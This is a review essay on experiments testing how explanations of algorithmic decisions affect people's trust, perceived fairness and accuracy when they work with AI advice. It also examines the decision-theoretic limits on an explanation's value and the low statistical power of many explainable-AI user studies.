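Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two things governments call transparency: making an algorithm accessible to outsiders and explaining its decisions. The scenarios were a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations affected trust more than access did, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, but the effects were not robust across the scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again raised trust, access also affected it, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion.

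The Dutch police use an algorithm that gives recommendations to members of the public. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version and tested it in two representative surveys. In the first, with 717 people, they explained the procedure, the rationale or both. Each type of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second survey, with 1,005 people, tested the effect of telling people how to get the result they wanted.

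Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Including a group that receives a placebic explanation, one with no real content, would test this. The German experiment included such a group and found that specific reasons had about four times the effect of empty ones, so effort alone cannot account for the full effect there.

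### Patients whose diagnosis changes

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems*, report results that depended on when they questioned participants. Eighty students each played a patient with abdominal pain who consulted a simulated AI, MediBot, over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. The patient improved, then got worse, and MediBot eventually changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease, the correct diagnosis.

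One group got no explanation of MediBot's diagnoses. Another got a tutorial beforehand on how MediBot starts with the most likely disease and can therefore be wrong. A third got a chart of disease probabilities each week, with a few sentences of reasoning. Averaged over the six weeks, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.58). The way satisfaction changed over time did differ (p = 0.01), and the weekly explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis. The tutorial did not improve satisfaction, but at the end, people who had seen it were more likely than the group that got no explanation to agree that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis.

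A second experiment, with 113 other students, gave a similar result. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.12). In the middle two weeks, while the diagnosis was in doubt, students who saw charts or similar past cases alongside written reasons were more satisfied than those who saw written reasons alone or no explanation. Before and after those two weeks, satisfaction and trust did not differ between groups.

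The average of all six ratings did not differ significantly between people given only written reasons and people given no explanation (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence of no effect, because with about 28 people in each group, the test statistic corresponds to a difference of half a standard deviation.

All participants, including those who received no explanations, rated how satisfying, sufficient and complete MediBot's explanations were. Low ratings from the group without explanations may partly reflect that they had nothing to rate.

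### One explanation, or several side by side

Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases, and statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation. In one online experiment, 325 people in five equal groups judged 12 refusals each. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw no explanation. In a second experiment, another 65 people saw the same applicant rejected by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation.

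When each person saw only one explanation style, the styles mostly made no significant difference. The exceptions were judgments of whether the process was fair in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and whether the decision used appropriate factors (p = 0.001). With four contexts and several statements in each, chance alone would produce about one result like the first. The second is harder to attribute to chance, so "no difference" slightly overstates the finding.

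When people saw all four styles, the differences were much clearer. Ratings of process fairness differed between styles for both loans (p < 0.001) and insurance (p = 0.004), as did ratings of the factors used. Ratings of whether the applicant deserved the outcome differed only for loans. Explanations that cited similar past cases were generally rated lowest, especially compared with counterfactuals. One participant in the earlier interviews had also objected that one employee's poor performance doesn't mean another will do badly, but approved of telling a rejected borrower that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough.

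A likely reason for the contrast is that people noticed differences between explanations once they could compare them. A design in which everyone sees every style usually has a statistical advantage too, because differences between generous and harsh raters no longer affect the comparison, but that probably does not explain the contrast here. The published statistics suggest that Binns and colleagues analysed the 65 people's ratings as if about 260 different people had given them, which removes the advantage.

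People who apply for a loan normally get one letter, so they can't compare an explanation that cites a past customer with one that says how much more they would need to earn. A side-by-side experiment therefore shows which explanation people prefer when they have a choice, and may greatly exaggerate how much the style affects someone who gets only one. However, Binns and colleagues point out that people who shop around for credit may well see several explanations. Their one-style experiment isn't quite realistic either, because by the twelfth case participants may have stopped noticing the explanation and looked only at the facts about the applicant.

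These results don't show that explaining a decision makes no difference to its recipient, because the published tests compare the four styles only with one another and leave out the group that got no explanation. Henning and Langenbach's participants also saw only one kind of reason each, and specific reasons made a large difference compared with none. The choice between a cause and a counterfactual made no significant difference overall (p = 0.22 for automated decisions), though it did for daycare. Together, the two studies suggest that for someone who gets a single letter, having a specific reason matters much more than its style.

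In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers each make eight choices between two hiring systems described in adjacent columns. One row read either "Meaningful explanation" or "No explanation given". Other rows covered who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether the applicant could appeal.

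Offering an explanation raised a system's chance of being chosen by 12.8 percentage points. In a design like this, that implies people chose the explained system about 63% of the time when only one of the two systems offered an explanation. The right to a human review after rejection raised the chance by 15.6 points, human involvement in the decision by 27.2 points, and a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% by 28.5 points. The explanation had about the same effect whether the system made few mistakes or many.

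Participants in this experiment chose a system that promised an explanation over one that openly withheld it, but none of them read an explanation. The result is good evidence that job seekers want explanations, and weak evidence on whether they would feel better treated after reading one.

### Whether a refusal drowns out its explanation

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) concludes that the result a person receives strongly shapes how fair the process seems, even when error rates suggest that the algorithm is fair. An explanation might therefore have little further effect. But Wang and colleagues also cite an older review of justice research by Brockner and Wiesenfeld, which found that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad results. Partly for this reason, Binns and colleagues used only refusals.

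The experiments above can't settle this, because none of them varied the outcome and the explanation independently. They do show that explanations can have an effect after bad news. Alam and Mueller's patients responded to explanations mainly while their treatment was failing, and Malin and colleagues found gains from explanations after a rejection.

But people remained dissatisfied despite those gains. Giving the AI's reason raised ratings of outcome fairness from 1.86 to 2.18, a little over a quarter of the way to the scale's midpoint of 3. Some decisions may seem unfair however they are explained. Binns and colleagues dropped a scenario in which a computer removed airline passengers from overbooked flights, because almost everyone in the interviews thought it very unfair whatever the explanation. An experiment limited to such cases would almost certainly produce a null result.

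### Imagined decisions and real ones

Some participants in these experiments imagined that the decision was about them, while others, including those in Henning and Langenbach's study, judged what had happened to someone else. None of them lost a real job, loan or daycare place. Wang and colleagues, who cite research showing that observers react differently from the people a decision targets, recruited job seekers, but the choices were still hypothetical.

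A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who don't receive welfare benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers pay them for accurate guesses. Asking people to try harder may therefore not make their guesses more accurate.

Experiments could overstate or understate the effect of explanations on real applicants. Real applicants may study an explanation closely because they need to know what to do next, or they may be too upset to care about it. Participants read what the researchers put in front of them. When Binns and colleagues first tried out their materials, people generally paid little attention to the explanations, so the researchers had to put the explanations in dialogue boxes. An organisation that adds a paragraph to its rejection letters can't count on that much attention.

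True controls are also rare. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) reports that job applicants rated an AI system with explained feedback as fairer than traditional recruitment, but they were comparing it with their own past experience, so the AI, the feedback and the explanations all changed at once. The older research on human recruiters that Malin and colleagues adapted included a field experiment as well as imagined rejections, but none of the AI experiments described here took place in the field.

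## How much an explanation could help in theory

When an explanation fails to raise accuracy, the explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left nothing for any explanation to add. Accuracy scores alone don't show which. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers who don't specify a task carefully can't say how good performance could have been. A disappointing result might mean that the technique failed, that the task was too easy or too hard, or that participants were pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

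In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose a way to estimate, before testing an explanation on anyone, how much it could improve decisions. They compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information on the screen.

### The ideal decision-maker

A decision task in this framework has a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown, and a prior probability for each. It also has a set of actions and a utility function, which scores every action in every state. A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting. In experiments on explained advice, the signals are the input X (a review, a scan, a defendant's record), the AI's output Ŷ and the explanation Z.

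In one of the researchers' examples, a doctor is deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 70% expects a score of 0.7 from a biopsy and should do it, while one who puts it at 30% expects only 0.3 and should leave the patient alone.

The ideal agent knows how often each signal occurs with each state. It updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score with a signal V is:

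R(V) = average over all values v of (highest expected utility of any action, given v)

Without any signal, the agent has to take the same action every time, and its score is R(∅). The researchers estimated from hospital records and chest X-rays that full use of the signals would raise the biopsy score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅).

Their Proposition 1 says that the explanation adds nothing to this agent's score:

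R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The reason is simple. Software computes the explanation from the input and the output, so someone who has both could in principle compute it too. The explanation therefore can't change what the ideal agent believes about the true state s:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The same beliefs lead to the same action and the same score. The researchers' formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision. They also derive a stronger result, that even the AI's output adds nothing if the agent can see everything the AI used, because the agent can compute the output from the same input.

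Explanations can still help real people, who miss things and may need help using information they already have. Thinking takes the ideal agent no effort, so it would see the way out of a maze immediately and have no use for a highlighted path. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people fall short of this ideal. The proposition also applies only to people who see the same input as the AI. If a model uses a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, the doctor can learn something new from both its output and its explanation.

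### Three measures of an explanation's value

The researchers distinguish the best possible gain, the part of it that people don't already achieve, and the gain measured in an experiment. In the table, A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(A) is the score of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions.

| Measure | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | what perfect use of the input would add to having no information |
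| Human-complementary value | R(A, X) − R(A) | what the input could still add to people's own decisions |
| Behavioural value | people's score with the explanation − their score without it | what an experiment observes |

An invented example shows how far apart the first two can be. Airport staff judge from scans whether each of 1,000 parcels contains a battery, and 500 do. The scan makes the answer clear for 960 of the parcels. The other 40 look identical on the scan, and half of them contain a battery, so nobody can do better than guess. The ideal agent gets 960 + 20 = 980 right. Staff who see the scan and an AI's advice get one of the clear cases wrong, so they get 979 right.

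theoretic value = 98.0 − 50.0 = 48 points

human-complementary value = 98.0 − 97.9 = 0.1 points

A perfect explanation could correct only one error per 1,000 parcels, even though the 48 points make the task look promising. If 100 people with explanations and 100 without each judged 50 parcels, the study would have about a 6% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the explanation did nothing. A null result is therefore very likely, and readers could learn nothing from it about the quality of the explanation. Nor does a score below 100% prove that there is much room for improvement, since 20 of the staff's 21 errors were unavoidable.

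Real tasks often leave more room for an explanation to help. In a house-price example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that perfect use of three facts about a house would cut the average percentage error by 24.2 points compared with knowing only the general spread of prices. When added to people's own estimates, the same facts could still cut the error by 9 points.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues applied a similar method to an existing dataset in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and unaided people's judgements carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still carried only about 30%, leaving much of the AI's information unused. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)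 likewise defines the value of an AI's output by its best possible use, and notes that people may misinterpret the output or give it the wrong weight.

Passing such a check does not mean that a given explanation will work, because the theoretic value depends only on the task and not on the explanation's quality. The researchers can also estimate how much information an ideal agent could get from an explanation alone. For the chest X-rays, similar past cases conveyed more than feature attributions did, but every kind of explanation conveyed far less than the full signals, so doctors would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

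### Two older experiments in this light

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used the framework to reanalyse the fake-review experiment of Lai and Tan and the review-sentiment experiment of Bansal and colleagues. Explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points in the fake-review experiment. In the sentiment experiment, they changed it by between −2 and +1 points and gave people almost no information they had not already used. On this reading, the sentiment experiment resembled the battery scans, and its null result reflects the task at least as much as the explanations.

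The gain in the fake-review experiment is harder to attribute to the explanations' content, because even random heatmaps produced a gain of about 7 points. About 5 of those points came from people agreeing with the AI more often, and the other 2 could be due to chance. Real explanations beat random ones by about 3 points, so their content can account for at most that much, and with 80 people per group even that difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

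Another part of the same experiment supports this interpretation. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice. These participants were still significantly more accurate than people who saw the predictions with no statement about accuracy. When the researchers explained that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10, participants' accuracy was about 7 points lower and no longer significantly better than with no statement. Almost any extra detail seems to have made people follow the AI more, unless they understood it as a warning.

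In the framework's terms, the information people had failed to use was mainly the AI's prediction, which was already on the screen. The explanations got them to use it, but a random heatmap had much the same effect. A large behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation gave people any information.

### How firm the "no room" finding is

The claim that explanations had nothing to add in the sentiment task is less certain than the observed changes in accuracy. Every review is unique, so an ideal agent that had seen each exact text before would always know the answer. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman grouped similar reviews into 10 to 100 clusters and estimated how well the clusters predicted the right answer. Their estimate depends on what information the clusters keep, and a reader may notice sarcasm or a change of mind in a review's last sentence that the clustering loses.

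The researchers warn that after such grouping, the ideal agent's score may no longer exceed what people could achieve with the original material. Participants in both experiments read the full reviews, so the estimate could understate the room left for improvement. The fake-review dataset didn't include the explanations, so the researchers had to recreate them from Lai and Tan's instructions.

The sentiment results give some reason for doubt. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right. Bansal and colleagues had deliberately chosen unambiguous reviews, so a careful reader could probably have corrected many of the remaining errors.

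Alternatively, opposite effects may have cancelled out. If an explanation had no overall effect because people already knew what it told them, adding it should not have changed their accuracy either when the AI was right or when it was wrong, but on the beer reviews their accuracy did change.

The two accounts are compatible, since an explanation can persuade people without informing them, but they differ on whether better explanations would help. Better explanations are pointless if the task has no room for improvement, but if people are accepting too much wrong advice, an explanation that helped them spot the AI's mistakes could raise accuracy.

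On the book reviews, by contrast, Bansal and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, explaining its prediction raised accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people working without the AI had judged those reviews correctly, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing its obvious mistakes. Whether an explanation misleads people may therefore depend on whether they could already solve the cases that the AI gets wrong.

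Lack of room for improvement is a more natural reason for the null result on criminal defendants. Even the AI was right only about 69% of the time, and nobody can tell for certain from a short record whether someone will reoffend. If 70% is close to the highest accuracy such a record allows, no explanation could have added more than a few points. Nobody has estimated that limit for this experiment.

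A lack of room for improvement is a poor explanation for the null result on visual puzzles, because every puzzle had a definite answer and students were often wrong even with AI help. The framework is also less informative about these puzzles, since an ideal agent that reasons without effort would score 100% however hard they are for people.

### An explanation designed to fill a gap

If explanations help by pointing to information that people miss, researchers should be able to design them to do that. Guo, Wu and colleagues tried this in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers disguised two features, the year of renovation and a rating of materials and finish, by labeling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their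 values, so people could make little sense of them.

Half the study used a model trained on all six features, and half used one trained only on the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's data to bring its accuracy down to the second's, and both were off by about 14% on average. The six-feature model therefore used more information that people lacked, without being more accurate.

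One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a standard feature attribution called SHAP, which lists how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price. A third group saw the same list with highlights on the features that gave the model information missing from people's own estimates. The researchers identified these features using unaided estimates they had collected from other people beforehand.

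With the six-feature model, people's average percentage error fell by 5.96 points when they saw only the prediction, 5.88 points with SHAP and 6.94 points with the highlights as well. The ordinary SHAP attributions again made no detectable difference, while the highlights improved the reduction by about a point. The interval for the highlights group (6.50 to 7.38) doesn't overlap with the intervals for the other two groups.

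With the four-feature model, error in the highlights group fell by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 for all three groups. If the groups count equally, the other two averaged about 6.3. The highlights therefore appear to have hurt with this model about as much as they helped with the other, so they made almost no difference across both. The theory predicts a smaller benefit when a model has less to add, but not harm. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports the advantage over SHAP without limiting it to one model.

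Guo, Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because they created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two of the AI's six inputs. People using an AI outside the laboratory would seldom have inputs disguised in this way.

### Whether people have to be able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a different account of why explanations fail. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is correct. For example, a path drawn through a maze lets people check that the maze has been solved. The paper compares this to a class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match.

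In their account, an explanation helps when it settles the question, whatever its format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the reader doesn't need to check further. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the review ends negatively. Most feature attributions resemble the film review example. Where the outcome is partly a matter of chance, as with reoffending, no explanation could verify a prediction.

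Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the correct answers and works out the rest alone:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.82

When a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, researchers call it complementary performance. In a table of 29 published results, Fok and Weld list five in which explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 in which explanations didn't allow this, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the other three, people with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

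This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had appeared, and they give no independent test for whether an explanation allows it. They also require more for success than an improvement on bare advice. They count the fake-review experiment as a failure because the AI would have done better alone, although explanations raised people's accuracy by up to 11 points. So the table can't show that unverifiable explanations never improve on bare advice, and Fok and Weld acknowledge studies in which explanations did.

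Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can help people who know something about the task, even if it doesn't show whether the answer is right. They describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker who could benefit. One gets only an imprecise version of the information in the input, and an explanation may make the same facts easier to see. The other has accurate beliefs but acts on them inconsistently. Such people can judge how far to trust the AI in a particular case by checking whether the highlighted features fit what they already know. Only people who know nothing about how the features relate to the answer need an explanation with direct information about correctness, such as the probability that the AI is right.

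A calculation supports the reply in principle. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-way choices, and its explanation looks odd to a knowledgeable reader in half of the cases where it is wrong and a tenth of those where it is right. The reader rejects the advice whenever the explanation looks odd, and is right in this share of cases:

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

The reader beats the AI without verifying any answers, but by only 2 points, even though the explanations expose half of the AI's mistakes. If explanations looked odd in a fifth of the cases the AI got right, instead of a tenth, the reader would score 74% and would do better to follow the AI every time.

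Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and accept that an explanation can expose a serious error, for example when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think explanations seldom help in this way, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons or right for bad ones. But if verification is a matter of degree, almost any explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones counts as "verifiable", and the theory is close to being true by definition.

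The reply therefore refutes the strict claim that an explanation must let people establish the answer to help them, but not the practical claim that other explanations rarely help much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how people could benefit from these other explanations, but there is little evidence that they do. The house-price highlights come closest to demonstrating a benefit, since people couldn't use them to verify a price, but the highlights appear to have helped with only one of the two models.

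Suppose an AI recommends the nearest of three exits from a maze. Fok and Weld predict that showing people only the shortest path to that exit won't produce complementary performance, because people would still have to work out the distances to the other two. They expect that showing the shortest paths to all three exits will. The LSAT gain that Cohen and colleagues found with comments on all four options fits this prediction. A direct test of Fok and Weld's theory would give people the same recommendation with either one path or all three.

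## What the studies could detect, and when a null result is evidence of no effect

Even when a task leaves plenty of room for an explanation to help, an experiment can miss the benefit because too few people took part. The smaller the benefit researchers want to detect, the more participants they need.

### How many people an experiment needs

For two groups of equal size, this formula gives roughly the number of people needed for 80% power, with the usual two-sided 5% threshold:

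n per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect size (Hedges' g without its small-sample correction). A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on language models used as graders, reports this multiple of 2.8 beside its null results. With n people per group, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations, and setting 2.8 × √(2/n) equal to d gives n ≈ 15.7/d².

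For a medium effect, a small one, and a pooled estimate of what explanations add to bare advice, the numbers are:

d = 0.5: 15.7 / 0.25 = 63 per group

d = 0.2: 15.7 / 0.04 = about 390 per group

d = 0.09: 15.7 / 0.0081 = about 1,940 per group

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size d, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If the pooled estimate is right, a two-group experiment needs nearly 3,900 participants to have a good chance of detecting the benefit of a typical explanation.

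The formula also gives the smallest effect that an experiment of a given size can detect 80% of the time. With 50 people per group, that effect is d = √(15.7 / 50) = 0.56. The last column of the table below converts d into points of accuracy, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| People per group | Smallest d detected 80% of the time | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
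| 20 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,940 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A benefit of 0.9 percentage points is about one more right answer in every 110 cases. That would hardly justify showing explanations to someone sorting hotel reviews, but it might in a cancer screening programme.

A single test has a different power for each effect size, so a study can be called "adequately powered" only for a stated effect size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* makes this point about critics who dismiss a study as underpowered, but it also applies to researchers who defend their own null results.

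### What low power does to significant results

Suppose the true effect is 0.09 and a team tests it with 50 people per group. The standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2, so only an observed difference of 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 or more counts as significant. The chance of getting one is about 7%, barely higher than the 5% chance if explanations had no effect.

If 1,000 teams ran this experiment, about 927 would report a null result, about 65 would report that explanations helped significantly, and about 8 would report that they did significant harm. The significant estimates would all be at least 0.39 in size, more than four times the true effect of 0.09, and on average they would be about five times too large. About one in nine of them would have the wrong sign.

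In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named these problems type M errors (wrong magnitude) and type S errors (wrong sign). They recommend estimating the risk of both before and after collecting data.

Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, for example, had a 7.2-point advantage over those who saw its standard output, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. With that standard error, a gain had to be at least about 7 points to be significant. If the reasoning really adds 2 points, any significant gain would have overstated the benefit at least threefold.

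These calculations depend on the assumed true effect. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.09, the experiment with 50 people per group would have about 70% power, and significant estimates would be only about 20% too large on average. The average effect across many kinds of explanation may also be a poor estimate of the effect of any one kind. For example, a path drawn through a maze could easily have a larger effect than a heatmap on a scan.

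*Powerful Myths* also warns against dismissing a significant result merely because the study was small. The 24-point gain on LSAT questions is an example. When each person answers ten questions, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, so groups of 20 would need to differ by about 10 points for the result to be significant. The observed gain was more than twice that, so selecting results for significance may have inflated it but is unlikely to have produced it.

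*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* goes further and argues that the two measures don't help researchers design or interpret studies. It proposes testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about, instead of whether it differs from zero. That would have been a better test for most experiments on explanations, but Type M error is still a useful warning that small studies with striking results may exaggerate the effect.

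### What else changes power

When someone judges only ten cases, their score depends a good deal on luck. Judging more cases reduces the effect of luck but leaves the real differences in skill between people. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, unaided participants judged 50 defendants each and averaged 63.7% correct, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Because variances add, the standard deviation due to differences between people is √(9.2² − 6.8²), or a little over 6 points.

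On those figures, the number of cases would change the required sample as follows:

| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores | People per group to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 470 |
| 20 | 12 points | 270 |
| 50 | 9 points | 150 |
| 200 | 7 points | 90 |

A study would need at least about 70 people per group, however many cases each person judged. The table also shows that d is a weak common scale, since the same 2-point gain gives a d of 0.12 with ten cases per person and 0.28 with 200.

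**Repeated measures.** When the same people work with and without explanations, each person is their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many participants as one with two separate groups. The second melanoma experiment had 76 dermatologists and a standard error of 1.1 points, so it could detect a true gain of about 3 points. With two separate groups of 38, the smallest detectable gain would have been about 7 points. The drawback of repeated measures is the risk of a practice effect, as in the melanoma experiments.

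Some researchers analyse every answer as if a different person had given it, as in the test on the plates of food. This counts only luck as a source of error and ignores differences in skill, so it understates the uncertainty and makes the analysis look more powerful. In the defendant task, it would put the standard deviation of a person's score at 6.8 points instead of 9.2 and raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 15%.

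**Several explanation groups.** Testing more kinds of explanation leaves fewer participants in each group. An experiment with 320 people in two equal groups can detect an effect as small as 0.31 standard deviations. Marusich and colleagues divided their 320 participants among one group that saw only GPT-4o's predictions and three that read differently worded explanations. A comparison between two groups of 80 can detect 0.44 standard deviations, or about 0.54 after their correction for comparing every pair. Each person judged 20 cases, so luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference is therefore more than 5 percentage points.

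Marusich and colleagues call their experiment large-scale and conclude from a non-significant overall test (p = 0.44) that the explanations "did not meaningfully impact" accuracy. But the experiment would probably have missed a 3-point gain, which would be meaningful in many settings. Comparing all 240 people who read explanations with the 80 who did not would have lowered the smallest detectable effect to 0.36, although it would have combined neutral explanations with deliberately manipulative ones.

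**Interactions.** Many theories of explanation predict an interaction, meaning that explanations help more in one situation than in another. To test whether they help more on hard cases than on easy ones, researchers have to estimate

(gain on hard cases) − (gain on easy cases)

If different people do the hard and easy cases, each gain is estimated from half the sample, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one gain from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Detecting an average gain of 0.5 takes 126 people in total, while detecting a difference of 0.5 between two gains takes about 500, and a difference half that size takes about 2,000.

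Cohen and colleagues tested whether explanations had a different effect when the AI's answer was right than when it was wrong, using the 27 students who solved visual puzzles in every condition. The estimated odds ratio was 0.83, where 1 would mean no difference, but the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.86. The researchers rightly advise caution, since the interval is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

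Adding participants cannot make up for having too few cases. If everyone answers the same four questions on which the AI is wrong, a study with a thousand participants will show precisely how explanations affect answers to those four questions, but much less about how they affect answers to others.

### The claim that low power was not to blame

Alufaisan and colleagues argued that their null result was not due to low power, since they had planned for more than 80% power to detect a medium effect. This claim can be checked against the figures they reported.

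Across all 300 participants, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.9 points, but part of that spread comes from differences between the six groups. Removing it, using the published test statistics, leaves about 9.8 points within groups. With 50 people in each group, the smallest gain they could detect 80% of the time within one dataset was therefore 0.56 × 9.8, or 5.5 points. Their power against smaller gains was much lower:

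| True gain from explanations | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 72% |
| 3 points | 33% |
| 1 point | 8% |

The comparison between explained and unexplained advice on one dataset, with 50 people in each group, had about 70% power to detect even a medium effect of 0.5, below the planned 80%. The planned figure better fits an overall test on all 300 people. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, which lowers power to about 56% if the correction covered the three groups within a dataset, and to about 36% if it covered all six groups.

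The census result is consistent with a useful benefit from explanations. The reported p-value of 0.28 corresponds to a difference of about 3 points if the correction covered three groups, and a larger difference if it covered six. The explained group must have scored higher, because it had the smaller p-value against the unaided group and all the groups were the same size. A 95% interval around 3 points runs from about −1 to +7. On the defendant task, the difference was smaller but the interval was about as wide.

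The claim therefore holds for large effects but not modest ones. Planning for a medium effect was reasonable for detecting the benefit of AI advice, which is about that large in the pooled experiments. But it was far too optimistic for detecting the extra benefit of explaining the advice. The experiment needed about 170 people per group to detect a 3-point gain on one dataset.

The researchers also point out that people scored well above chance and well below perfect. This addresses the concern that the task was too hard or too easy to show an effect, but not whether the sample was large enough.

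### How researchers choose their sample sizes

Alufaisan and colleagues at least gave a reason for their sample size, which most researchers in the field do not. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with user studies of explainable AI, published between January 2012 and July 2022. They accepted almost any rationale, including a rule of thumb or a limited budget, but found none in 194 papers (88%). Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Describing the work as pilot, preliminary or exploratory might have excused the omission, but only 11 of the 220 papers did so.

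The 26 papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples (p = 0.009). Careful teams may both write a justification and recruit more people, so this doesn't show that writing one leads to larger samples. A sample may also be large enough even if the paper doesn't justify it.

Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the papers stated conclusions about people or users in general, 127 of them without justifying the sample size. Among the quantitative papers, sample sizes did not differ significantly between those with broad conclusions and those with restricted ones (p = 0.061). Peters and Carman take this as a sign that many of the broad conclusions had too little support. But this null result did not hold when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, as the papers with broader conclusions then had significantly larger samples (p = 0.027).

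Newer audits cover human-computer interaction as a whole. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract statistics from all 1,692 quantitative papers published between 2019 and 2023 at CHI, the field's main conference. About 600 of the papers reported effect sizes that the researchers could convert to a common scale. In those papers, the median sample was 50 people for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons within the same people.

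A study of 50 people, split into two groups of 25, can detect an effect of 0.79, or about 8 points of accuracy on the scale used above. The researchers estimate that a medium between-group effect at CHI is 0.44, and with two groups of 25, it would be significant only about a third of the time. Even 0.44 is probably too high, because small studies overstate the effects they detect and some papers give effect sizes only for significant results. The extraction of effect sizes was also incomplete. In a check on 25 papers, GPT-4o missed 42 of the 130 relevant ones, though it invented none.

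Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used a power analysis. Research on computer security with human participants looks similar:

- *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that about half the studies could reach 80% power for a medium effect, and almost none could for a small one.
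- Slides by the Behavioural Security and Privacy Group (2025) count 8 power analyses in 74 quantitative papers on usable security from 2020 and 2021.
- Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 54 papers on software developers and found many studies too small to detect even large effects.

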